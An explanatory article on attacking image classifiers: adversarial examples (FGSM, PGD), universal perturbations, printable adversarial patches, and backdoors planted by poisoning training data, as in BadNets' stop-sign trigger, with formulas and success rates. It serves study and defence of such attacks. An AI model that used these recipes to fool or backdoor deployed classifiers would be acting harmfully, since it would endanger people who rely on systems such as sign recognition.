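# Adversarial examples, universal adversarial patches and backdoor triggers in image classifiers

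## Adversarial examples, universal patches and backdoors: the basic ideas

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit sign". Adversarial examples and backdoors are two ways of deliberately making it return a wrong label. To make an adversarial example, an attacker changes an image so that a finished model mislabels it. To make a backdoor, also known as a trojan, an attacker tampers with the model itself, usually during training, so that it later responds to a pattern the attacker has chosen. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), researchers had fooled spam filters with adversarial examples by 2004 and deep neural networks by 2013. The first backdoor attacks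 on image classifiers date from 2017.

Adversarial examples and backdoors can be hard to tell apart in use. Vassilev and colleagues describe an adversarial attack on face recognition in which the attacker wears printed eyeglass frames to pass for someone else. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, also use glasses to illustrate a backdoor. Their face recognition system works normally until a person in black frames appears, and then identifies that person as an administrator. Researchers have fooled ordinary sign classifiers with black and white stickers, and the stock example of a backdoor is a post-it note that makes a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, so a bystander would see a sticker on a sign in both cases.

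### Images, weights and gradients

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 numbers, one brightness value per pixel, and a colour image has three values per pixel. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels from black to white. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255.

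A classifier is a function from that list to a label. It uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. With only two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the label.

Training sets a model's weights by reducing a loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high score and large when it does not. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write the loss as J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the weights, x for the image and y for the correct label. The gradient of the loss lists, for each number that could change, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them a small step to lower the loss, using a large collection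 of labelled images. An attacker with a copy of the trained model can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjust the pixels to raise the loss until the model's predicted label changes.

Without some limit this would be trivial, since anyone can get the label "dog" by replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog. The attacker therefore works within a limit called a perturbation budget. The most common budget caps the largest change to any single pixel, known as the ℓ∞ norm of the change. Another caps the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels if the others barely change. The budget is a proxy for the real requirement that a person still sees in the altered image what was there before.

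Two percentages recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of altered test images that receive the label the attacker wants. Some papers report a looser figure, the fooling rate, which counts any change of label. With a thousand classes, an 80% ASR is harder to reach than an 80% fooling rate, because an image counts only if it receives the one label the attacker chose.

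### Four attacks and what each attacker controls

An **adversarial example** is an input altered to make a trained model misclassify it, while a person still sees the original class. The attacker controls only the input. The change is usually computed for one image and must be recomputed for each new one. To compute it, the attacker needs the model's weights in a white-box attack, or, in a black-box attack, either the model's answers to repeated queries or a substitute model to prepare the attack on. A substitute can work because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

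A **universal adversarial perturbation** (UAP) is one fixed, faint pattern that causes misclassification when added to most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) sets two conditions on the pattern v. Its size must not exceed a limit ξ, and adding it to a randomly drawn image x must change the label with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate the attacker will tolerate. *BackWeak* (2025), a paper on backdoors, keeps both conditions and also requires x + v to be a valid image. The 2016 perturbations changed each pixel by at most 10 levels, in images whose brightest pixel averages about 250, and changed the labels of 78 to 94% of validation images on six networks of that time. The attacker again controls only the input, but computes the pattern once, in advance.

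An **adversarial patch** is a small, visible image region, found by optimization, that causes misclassification wherever someone pastes it into an image or places it in a scene. Its area is limited, but it doesn't have to be faint. As before, the attacker controls only the input. The names can be confusing because Gao and colleagues use "UAP" for "universal adversarial patch" and include the faint patterns under that term.

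A **backdoor** is a response to a chosen pattern, the trigger, that someone deliberately put into the model. The attacker acts before the model goes into use, often by altering part of the training data, which is known as poisoning, but the attacker can also alter the training code or the weights. According to the documentation of TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting backdoors, an effective backdoor has a trigger that is rare in normal operation and that the attacker can ideally produce at will, and the model behaves normally without it. High accuracy on clean inputs is therefore part of the attack, because it lets a good backdoor pass the ordinary tests that can catch conventional poisoning, which lowers accuracy for all users.

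### The NIST definitions

The 2025 NIST taxonomy (AI 100-2) distinguishes evasion attacks, which occur at the deployment stage, from poisoning attacks, which occur at the training stage. In an evasion attack, the adversary aims to produce adversarial examples, which Vassilev and colleagues define as samples whose classification can be changed to "an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice". A very small change to the input is often enough. Backdoor poisoning attacks "cause the targeted model to misclassify samples containing a particular backdoor pattern or trigger".

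The taxonomy also sorts attacks by whether the attacker can control the training data, the model's parameters, the test data or the source code, whether they can query the model, and how limited their control over labels is. Backdoor attacks usually require control of both training and test data, and Vassilev and colleagues call them the only attacks in the literature that do. But they add that an attacker can also plant a backdoor through the source code, which matters when the owner of a model pays someone else to train it. TrojAI also allows for triggers that occur naturally, as long as they appear only when the attacker wants the wrong answer, and in that case the attacker doesn't alter the input at all.

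The glossary's definitions of adversarial examples and backdoor patterns overlap. It defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" at deployment time, which also describes a stop sign with a post-it on it, shown to a backdoored model. The definition of a backdoor pattern is narrower, because it covers only patterns that act on a model "that has been subject to a backdoor poisoning attack". A pattern's effect is therefore not enough to identify it as a trigger. One must also know whether the model was poisoned, which a user who downloaded the model usually cannot look up.

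### An invented example with 10,000 pixels

The next example uses an invented classifier to keep the arithmetic easy. It sorts grey images of 10,000 pixels into two classes, A and B. Each pixel has a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. The classifier multiplies each pixel's value by its weight and adds the results to get a score. It chooses A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. A model that uses only a weighted sum like this is called a linear classifier.

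Suppose an image of class A has a score of 2. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative weight, each by 0.025, which we assume pushes no pixel out of range. Each change lowers the score by 0.025 × 0.01 = 0.00025. Together, the 10,000 changes lower it by 2.5, from 2 to −0.5, so the label becomes B. Each pixel changes by about six brightness levels, less than the ten that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe as nearly imperceptible. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score by only 0.025, a hundredth as much, because the effects of the individual pixel changes on the score would mostly cancel.

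That calculation used only the signs of the weights and nothing about the image, so the same pattern lowers the score of every image by 2.5. This makes it a universal perturbation. It flips every image that scores between 0 and 2.5. Images that score above 2.5 keep their label, and images already in class B move further into it.

The attacker can also use a patch. On a grey image where every pixel is 0.5, the attacker can set 500 pixels, 5% of the image, to pure black or pure white, whichever opposes the sign of the pixel's weight. Each pixel changes by 0.5, so the total effect is again 500 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 2.5. On other images, the effect would depend on which pixel values the patch replaced.

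Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general form of the argument. If the budget is ε, the weights have an average size of m and there are n pixels, the score can shift by ε × m × n. The shift grows with the number of pixels even though the budget per pixel stays the same, so many changes too small to notice add up to a large one. When they tried this on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The images were much smaller than in the invented example, at 784 pixels, and the budget was ten times larger, at 0.25. The digits stayed readable because they are almost pure black and white. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that they behave linearly enough for the same sum to work, and presented experiments that supported this.

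The invented classifier now has one extra pixel in a corner. The pixel is black, with value 0, in every real image, and its weight is 0. Someone with access to the model file changes that weight to −5. Every real image keeps its score, because −5 × 0 is 0, so clean accuracy is unchanged and no test on unaltered images, however large, could reveal the edit. But if the attacker lights the corner pixel to half brightness, the score drops by 2.5, which flips the same images that the faint pattern flipped. At full brightness the score drops by 5, which also flips the images that score between 2.5 and 5. Before the edit, lighting the pixel did not change the score.

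*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) reports a backdoor triggered by a single pixel in a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. According to the paper, adversarial examples and backdoors both add a feature to the input that the model treats as evidence for some class. To make an adversarial example, the attacker has to analyse the model to find such a feature, whereas a backdoor attacker introduces one.

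Gao and colleagues go nearly as far, describing the universal patch as a kind of "ghost" backdoor, an intrinsic property of a model that nobody has tampered with. They name two differences. The attacker can choose any trigger, whereas the form of the patch depends on the model. Triggers also usually succeed more often, especially when the attacker wants a particular label. The invented classifier shows both differences. The faint pattern has to follow the signs of 10,000 weights, while any unused pixel could have served in place of the corner one. The planted weight can also be any size. At −101, the lit pixel would flip every possible image in class A, since no image can score above 100.

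Neither difference helps a user much, though. Someone who finds a pattern that flips many images does not know whether an attacker chose it freely, and there is no clear cutoff for a high success rate. In the invented case, the surest check would be to compare the model with its earlier version, in which the corner pixel had no effect, but people who get their models from elsewhere seldom have that version.

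Training normally starts from random weights, so suppose the corner weight had started at −5 by chance, without anyone editing it. Training on real images would never correct it, because the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is proportional to the pixel's value, which is always 0 in those images. (Real starting weights are far smaller than 5, and many training recipes shrink unused weights.) The resulting model would have exactly the same weights as the tampered one, yet by the NIST wording one has a backdoor and the other does not. If the faint pattern and the lit pixel flip the same images to the same label, could someone with only the finished model find any difference between them, apart from how they came about?

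## Attacks on finished models: perturbations and patches found by optimization

In the invented classifier, an attacker could get a universal pattern directly from the weights, because changing a given pixel had the same effect on the score in every image. In a deep network, that effect depends on the other pixels, so the attacker has to calculate it for a particular image. This is why researchers learned to attack single images first.

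In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization routine, to search for a very small change to an image that would make a network label it differently. The changes they found were often invisible, and on handwritten digits, changes computed for one network also worked well against others.

### Attacking one image

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

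x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J(θ, x, y) is the loss for the correct label y, and ∇ₓ takes its gradient with respect to the pixels, giving one slope per pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so a pixel with a slope of 3 and a pixel with a slope of 0.003 move equally far. Multiplying by ε changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, and adding this change to x gives the altered image x′. If the loss is linear in the pixel values, no other change within the limit raises it more, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and changing one pixel less doesn't allow another to change more. On the invented linear classifier, FGSM gives exactly the pattern that followed the signs of the weights.

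To aim for a particular label t, the attacker makes two changes to the formula, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out next to the original:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, t))

The loss now refers to the target label, and the minus sign lowers it, which makes the network more confident in t.

Either version needs only one gradient computation per image. Goodfellow and colleagues used the method to make GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. A maxout network, another deep model, misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

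FGSM is fast, but as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, nobody designed it to find the smallest possible change. It also relies on the slopes at the original image, and these may be different by the time every pixel has moved. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. In the notation of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), with the current image written out in full, each step is:

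xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here t is the step number, not a label, and α is the step size. Π denotes projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest image inside it. When the budget caps the change to each pixel, projection clips each pixel to its allowed range. Suppose a pixel starts at brightness level 100, the budget is 8 levels and each step is 2. Four steps upward take the pixel to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so projection returns it to 108. If the slope has changed direction by then, the fifth step takes the pixel down to 106 instead. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step.

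The same 2017 paper also uses PGD for defence. It treats robust training as a contest in which an attacker raises the loss as far as the budget allows and the training process adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss. In practice, this means training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training.

### One pattern for most images

A perturbation made by FGSM or PGD is tailored to its image, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it does much less when added to others. Their universal perturbation is a running total of such changes. The attacker starts with a blank pattern, v = 0, and a set X of sample images, and goes through the images in turn. If adding v already changes an image's label, v stays as it is. Otherwise the attacker computes the smallest further change, Δvᵢ, that takes the image xᵢ + v out of its current class.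 The attacker adds this change to the pattern and projects the result back within the size limit ξ:

v ← P(v + Δvᵢ)

If the limit applies to each pixel, the projection P clips every entry of v to the range from −ξ to +ξ. If it applies to the ℓ2 norm, P shrinks the whole pattern by a common factor. After each pass through X, the attacker counts the share of images whose label v changes, and stops once that share reaches 1 − δ. An update that works for one image can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the attacker usually makes several passes. The procedure looks for a universal pattern within the limit, not the smallest one, and taking the images in a different order produces a different pattern.

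Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the patterns from 10,000 training images, ten per class, and tested them on 50,000 others. When each pixel could change by at most 10 brightness levels, the fooling rates on the new images were within two percentage points of those on the training images, so the patterns generalized beyond the sample. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

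They also tested each pattern on the networks they had not used to compute it. Each row below gives the fooling rates for one pattern, in per cent.

| Pattern computed on | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 73.5 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| VGG-16 | 73.1 | 78.3 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
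| GoogLeNet | 39.8 | 39.2 | 45.5 | 78.9 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 93.3 | 74.0 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 48.4 | 71.8 | 93.7 |

Every pattern changed fewer labels when it was moved to another network, but none changed fewer than 39%. The loss was small between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ mainly in depth. Transfer also depended on direction. The VGG-19 pattern changed 64.0% of VGG-F's labels, whereas the VGG-F pattern changed only 42.1% of VGG-19's. An attacker who doesn't know which network a target uses would therefore do better to start from VGG-19 than from VGG-F.

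Training on the patterns did not remove the weakness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more passes over its training set, adding one of ten universal patterns to about half of the images. A new pattern computed against the retrained network changed its labels for 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining. Repeating the procedure gave 80.0%, and further rounds never brought the rate below 76.2%.

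### Why one direction works on so many images

It isn't obvious that universal perturbations should exist. Between any two classes there is a decision boundary, made up of the images that the network scores equally for both. The smallest change that flips an image's label is perpendicular to the nearest part of this boundary. If that direction varied from image to image with no pattern, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as the random noise needed to fool the network, which for ImageNet has an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000. The universal perturbations had a norm of 2,000. At that size, one of them changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels, while random noise changed 10%.

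Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore suspected that the boundaries near different images face in related directions. For many images, they computed the smallest change that would flip the label, scaled these changes to the same length and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how much of the changes lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. These values shrink slowly when the changes are unrelated, but for CaffeNet they fell quickly, so a small number of directions accounted for most of the changes. A random pattern built from the top 100 directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of images not used in the calculation. That is well above 10% but well below 85%, so the shared directions explain only some of the effect. Part of the gap exists because the algorithm searches for a good combination of directions, whereas this test picked one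 at random.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) formalised the idea in two theorems in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. The first assumes that the decision boundary is flat near each image. If the directions perpendicular to the boundary lie almost entirely in a space of m dimensions, then there is a pattern that changes the predicted class of most images when added or subtracted. Its length is of the order of √m times the distance from an image to the boundary, while random noise needs a length of about √d times that distance, where d is the number of values in the image. In a linear classifier with L classes, m is at most L − 1. With 1,000 classes, √m is therefore at most about 32, while √d is about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

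The words "added or subtracted" matter because in the invented two-class example the pattern flipped only images in A, and flipping images in B would have required the opposite pattern. The flat model also fits deep networks poorly, because their flipping directions typically spread over more dimensions than there are classes. In that case, the theorem allows patterns much larger than the ones researchers find.

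The other theorem takes the shape of the boundary into account. A boundary has positive curvature when it bends around the image like the wall of a small round room, where walking in almost any direction soon leads to the wall. Even a sideways change to the image can then cross the boundary, whereas a change parallel to a flat boundary never would. Suppose that, within an m-dimensional space, the boundary bends at least as sharply as a circle of radius 1/κ for most directions and almost all images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that a universal perturbation then exists with a length of roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, taking the distance to the boundary as 1 and leaving out a factor for the tolerated failure rate. A more sharply curved boundary allows a smaller perturbation, which only has to be added to images, never subtracted.

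They tested the assumption on LeNet, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They measured the curvature near 100 training images and kept the directions in which it was strongest on average. Random patterns drawn from those directions, at a fifth of the size that random noise needs, changed the network's labels for nearly 85% of new images. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Patterns drawn from the flipping directions without regard to curvature changed fewer labels.

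Some of the strongly curved directions were the same in LeNet and in a network of a different design, which would explain why universal patterns transfer. The same directions can produce many patterns, which would also explain the disappointing retraining result, since a network that has learned to resist ten of them is still vulnerable to the rest.

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute universal perturbations to highly curved decision boundaries. The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns how close a single image is to a boundary and the second concerns what many images have in common. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) supports the shared-direction part of the second theory, reporting that the curved directions are largely common across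 images. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that a curved boundary is not in general easier to cross than a flat one, since what matters is its distance from the image, and that the link between curvature and vulnerability is an observation about neural networks rather than a rule for all classifiers.

### The adversarial patch

A universal perturbation has to change pixels all over the image, which is easy in a file and hard in front of a camera. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be faint and confined it to one area instead. They looked for the patch p̂ that solves:

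p̂ = arg maxₚ E [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

A(p, x, l, t) is the image x with the patch p, transformed by t (for example, rotated or rescaled), pasted at location l. Pr(ŷ | …) is the network's probability for the target label ŷ, and E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. To find p̂, the attacker pastes the current patch into a batch of images at random positions, angles and sizes, computes how each pixel of the patch affects the target's probability, adjusts the patch, and repeats with a fresh batch. A patch that worked only against one background or only when upright would score badly on this average, so the optimization favours patterns that work almost anywhere.

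Brown and colleagues chose "toaster" as the target class and used five ImageNet classifiers. They made some patches with access to every model they attacked, and made others with access to four of the models and tested them on the fifth. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random locations in 400 test images. As a control, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which was far less effective. This rules out the explanation that the classifiers were correctly recognizing a picture of a toaster in the image.

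The patch works reliably only above a certain size. To force a chosen label on an unfamiliar model, in any image and at any position, it had to be significantly larger than the changes that suffice when the attacker knows the model and the image and will accept any wrong label. In that easier setting, other researchers fooled a classifier on most images by changing one pixel out of 1,024.

For the physical test, Brown and colleagues printed the patch on an ordinary colour printer. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. However, VGG-16 was one of the models used to make the patch, and a single scene is little evidence of how often the attack works. On a third-party image recognition app, the patch had some effect only when it filled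 a significant part of the picture. The printable version also comes with a recommendation to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. Brown and colleagues had not adjusted the colours for printing, which may explain some of the lost effectiveness.

They suggest that the patch exploits the way people set up classification tasks. A photograph may show several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent item, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. They predicted, but didn't test, that a system that labels every object separately would report a toaster where the patch is, and that its labels for the rest of the scene wouldn't change.

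The patch is visible, but the attacker can make it without knowing the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects in the scene, and can prepare it once and share it for others to print. Defences against faint perturbations may not stop it, because they assume that the changes to the image are small. Visibility doesn't always matter, because many systems run without a person checking each image, and a person who noticed the sticker might take it for art. Brown and colleagues also disguised a patch as a tie-dyed peace sign, and it kept much of its effect.

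### What still works in 2025 and 2026

All six networks in the 2016 experiments were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Many current systems use vision transformers, which cut the image into tiles and learn how the tiles relate. Others use CLIP-type encoders, which learn from images and their captions. A CLIP encoder turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. To use it as a classifier, someone writes a short text for each class, such as "an image of a dog", and the system picks the text whose list is most similar to the image's.

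Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed universal perturbations against collections of up to 64 CLIP encoders and tested them on nine encoders outside the collection. The attacker uses the basic step from FGSM and PGD, moving every pixel of the pattern by half a brightness level according to the sign of a gradient, then clipping the pattern at 12 levels. The method is new in how it chooses models. At each step, it picks a few encoders that the current pattern fools least, while also giving some preference to those it has seldom tried, so the attacker doesn't have to compute gradients for all 64.

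Their untargeted success rate is the share of a model's original accuracy that the attack destroys. Averaged over eight datasets and the nine unseen encoders, a pattern made with a single encoder scored 48.4%. The score rose to 69.2% with 16 encoders, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64. On ImageNet alone, the best pattern scored 63.4%. Huang and colleagues also tried a pattern that other researchers had computed on three ordinary convolutional ImageNet classifiers, including VGG-16. It scored 50.8%, about the same as the best earlier attack designed for CLIP. Attacks can therefore still transfer between models with different architectures and training methods. In their tests, however, patterns made with convolutional CLIP encoders worked poorly against transformers, while patterns made with transformers did work against convolutional encoders.

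For targeted attacks, they added the attacker's text to the list of classes and counted a success only when the altered image was closest to that text. The patterns made with 64 encoders succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across ten target texts. The rate was 100% on CIFAR-10, where the target text competes with ten other classes, but 57.2% on ImageNet, where it competes with a thousand.

Their patches reached a still higher untargeted score, 96.0% with 64 encoders compared with 49.9% with 16. Some of the gain may come from a bigger patch, however, because the optimizer chose the patch's area subject to a penalty for size, and Huang and colleagues set that penalty three times lower for the 64-encoder patch. They also optimized the patch for a single position in the image, whereas Brown and colleagues moved theirs around, so the figures do not show how well it would work in other positions.

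Adversarial training helps against some of these attacks. Huang and colleagues tested two CLIP encoders that other researchers had trained to resist changes of up to two brightness levels per pixel. The encoders resisted the faint universal patterns, even though these were larger than the changes used in training, but remained vulnerable to patches and to perturbations limited by their ℓ2 norm.

*Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches designed for convolutional object detectors also fool transformer classifiers. The study leaves a comparison with random-noise patches to future work, so some of the effect could come from simply covering part of the image. The photograph of a toaster served as a control for this in the 2017 experiments, and *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a benchmark of ready-made patches optimized on several models, includes random patches for the same reason.

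Ready-made collections make such tests easy for both defenders and attackers. Huang and colleagues have released their collection, X-TransferBench, which includes targeted and untargeted universal patterns. New methods keep appearing. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, cites several from 2025. Research also covers models other than classifiers. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a single patch that transfers between models that control robots using camera images and written instructions.

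*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls universality a fundamental property of adversarial examples rather than a product of particular architectures. The results of Huang and colleagues support a weaker claim. When they applied their 64-encoder pattern to systems that describe images or answer questions about them, it cut one system's caption score by 64.1% but lowered another's accuracy on a set of visual questions by only 4.0%.

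### Fixed, reusable and aimed at one class

A PGD example is made for one image, so it has little in common with a backdoor trigger apart from the wrong label it produces. A targeted patch or targeted universal perturbation is much more like a trigger. It is fixed, so the attacker can make it before knowing what the camera will see. Others can reuse it without the model or any technical skill. It also makes the model give very different images the same label, chosen by the attacker.

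Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations made GoogLeNet assign images from most classes to one of a few dominant labels, even though the algorithm that generated the perturbations did not target any particular label. They suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

Huang and colleagues make the comparison with backdoors themselves, calling their targeted pattern a "test-time backdoor trigger" that requires no poisoning. If k(x) is the label a clean model gives to image x, and t is the target, such a pattern v succeeds when:

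Pr[ k(x + v) = t ] ≥ 1 − δ

*BackWeak* defines a successful backdoor by the same inequality, applied to a tampered model that also stays accurate on clean images. It also requires that a benign model assign the label t to triggered images with only a small probability. A targeted universal perturbation fails this requirement because it works on benign models. Some researchers call such a pattern a natural backdoor.

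Using the condition as a test would require at least one benign model for the same task, and the result could still be hard to interpret. A suspicious pattern that also works on several independently trained models probably exploits a weakness they share, unless they all learned from the same poisoned data. But a pattern that works on only one model wasn't necessarily planted, because natural patterns also lose much of their effect on other models. Nobody had tampered with GoogLeNet or VGG-16, yet the pattern computed on GoogLeNet changed 78.9% of that network's labels and 39.2% of VGG-16's.

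## Attacks during training: how a backdoor is implanted

A backdoor attacker, unlike someone optimizing a patch, chooses the pattern first and then makes the model respond to it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that ordinary training can do this if some of the training images carry the pattern and a false label. The paper considers users who pay an outside company to train a network and users who download a trained network and adapt it to a new task. Both can measure the network's accuracy but did not see how it was trained.

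An attacker could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's answer, but a user who had specified the architecture (the number, size and type of the layers) would see the extra network. Gu and colleagues therefore asked whether the network the user ordered could learn both to classify images and to respond to the trigger.

### Stamping, relabelling and training

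To poison a training set, the attacker picks some of its images, stamps the trigger on a copy of each, gives the copies the label that triggered images should receive, and adds them to the set. Training then proceeds more or less as usual. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) has a formula for the stamping step that covers both solid and see-through triggers:

x̃ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + (1 − α) · (x ⊙ m) + α · (m ⊙ p)

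Here x is the original image, p is the trigger pattern and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask m is 1 at the pixels the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere. The first term leaves the image unchanged outside the trigger. The other two terms mix the image and the pattern inside the trigger, and the blending factor α sets the pattern's share. With α = 1, the pattern completely replaces the pixels it covers, as in BadNets. With α = 0.2, a pixel with brightness 100 under a trigger pixel with brightness 250 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130.

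The invented two-class classifier shows why training picks up the trigger. The corner pixel was black in every real image, so training never changed its weight. An attacker can add copies of class A images to the training set, with the corner pixel lit and the label changed to B. Lowering the corner weight reduces the loss on these copies and has no effect on any other image, so training keeps lowering it until the copies score below zero. The copies also pull the other 10,000 weights towards B, but the originals, still labelled A, pull them back. A copy and its original differ only in the corner pixel, so only the corner weight can separate them. The attacker no longer has to open the model file or know which weight to change.

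Gu and colleagues set two conditions for a successful attack:

A(F_adv, D_valid) ≥ a*

F_adv(x) = l(x) ≠ F_honest(x) for every x that contains the trigger

The first condition is that the backdoored network F_adv must reach the accuracy A = a* that the user demands on the user's own validation images, D_valid, or the user will reject it. The attacker must achieve this without seeing those images. The second condition is that the network must give triggered images the label l(x) that the attacker planned, while an honestly trained network must give them a different label. Like the *BackWeak* definition, this rules out universal patches that also fool honestly trained networks.

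### Digits and traffic signs

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

Gu and colleagues used the single-pixel trigger to try all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In every case, at least 99.91% of triggered images received the planned label. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell slightly. They also trained a network to label every digit as the next one up when the trigger was present. It did so for more than 99% of triggered images, and its error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network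 without the backdoor. The same trigger led to a different wrong answer for each digit, so the network can't simply have learned to associate a bright corner with one class.

Poisoning a larger share of the training set raised the error on clean digits and lowered it on triggered ones. Poisoning 10% was enough for the attack to work, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports an ASR above 99% at that level. In some cases, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings to get the network to learn the poisoned data. An attacker who only supplies images cannot change those settings.

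They then turned to a system that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. For each trigger they trained a network to label stop signs that carried it as speed limit signs. They do not give the share of images they poisoned. The results, in per cent, were:

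| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed limit signs | ASR on stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Average clean accuracy fell by at most 2.9 points, but accuracy on speed limit signs fell in all three networks, by 12 points in the one with the bomb trigger. Whether these networks meet the first condition therefore depends on whether the user checks accuracy for each type of sign and knows what a network without a backdoor would have scored.

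In another version of the attack, the yellow square made the network assign each sign to a random wrong class. That network labelled 86.4% of clean images correctly but only 1.3% of triggered ones. A network trained without the backdoor still labelled 82.0% of triggered images correctly, so the square was not simply hiding the sign. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. Like the test of the printed toaster patch on a table, this test covered a single scene, but the Post-it note, unlike the patch, needed no optimization.

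### Retraining for another task

Users often adapt a trained network instead of training a new one. A common method is to keep the convolutional layers, which detect shapes and textures, and retrain only the layers after them. Gu and colleagues did this with a backdoored network for US traffic signs, retraining its three final layers from scratch on a clean set of Swedish signs in five classes.

The network adapted from the backdoored one classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% of a network adapted from one without a backdoor. When the signs carried the trigger, accuracy fell to 61.6% for the first network and 70.2% for the second. The new final layers were trained on images without the trigger, so the attacker could still lower accuracy but could no longer choose the wrong label.

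The backdoor survived because part of it was in the layers that the user kept. Three groups of neurons (the units that make up a layer) in the last convolutional layer of the US network were active only when the trigger was present, and they behaved the same way in the Swedish network. An attacker can strengthen the backdoor before releasing the model by increasing the weights that lead into these neurons. Multiplying them by 20 lowered accuracy on triggered Swedish signs to 45.1%, 25 points below the network without the backdoor, though accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version, not from poisoning alone.

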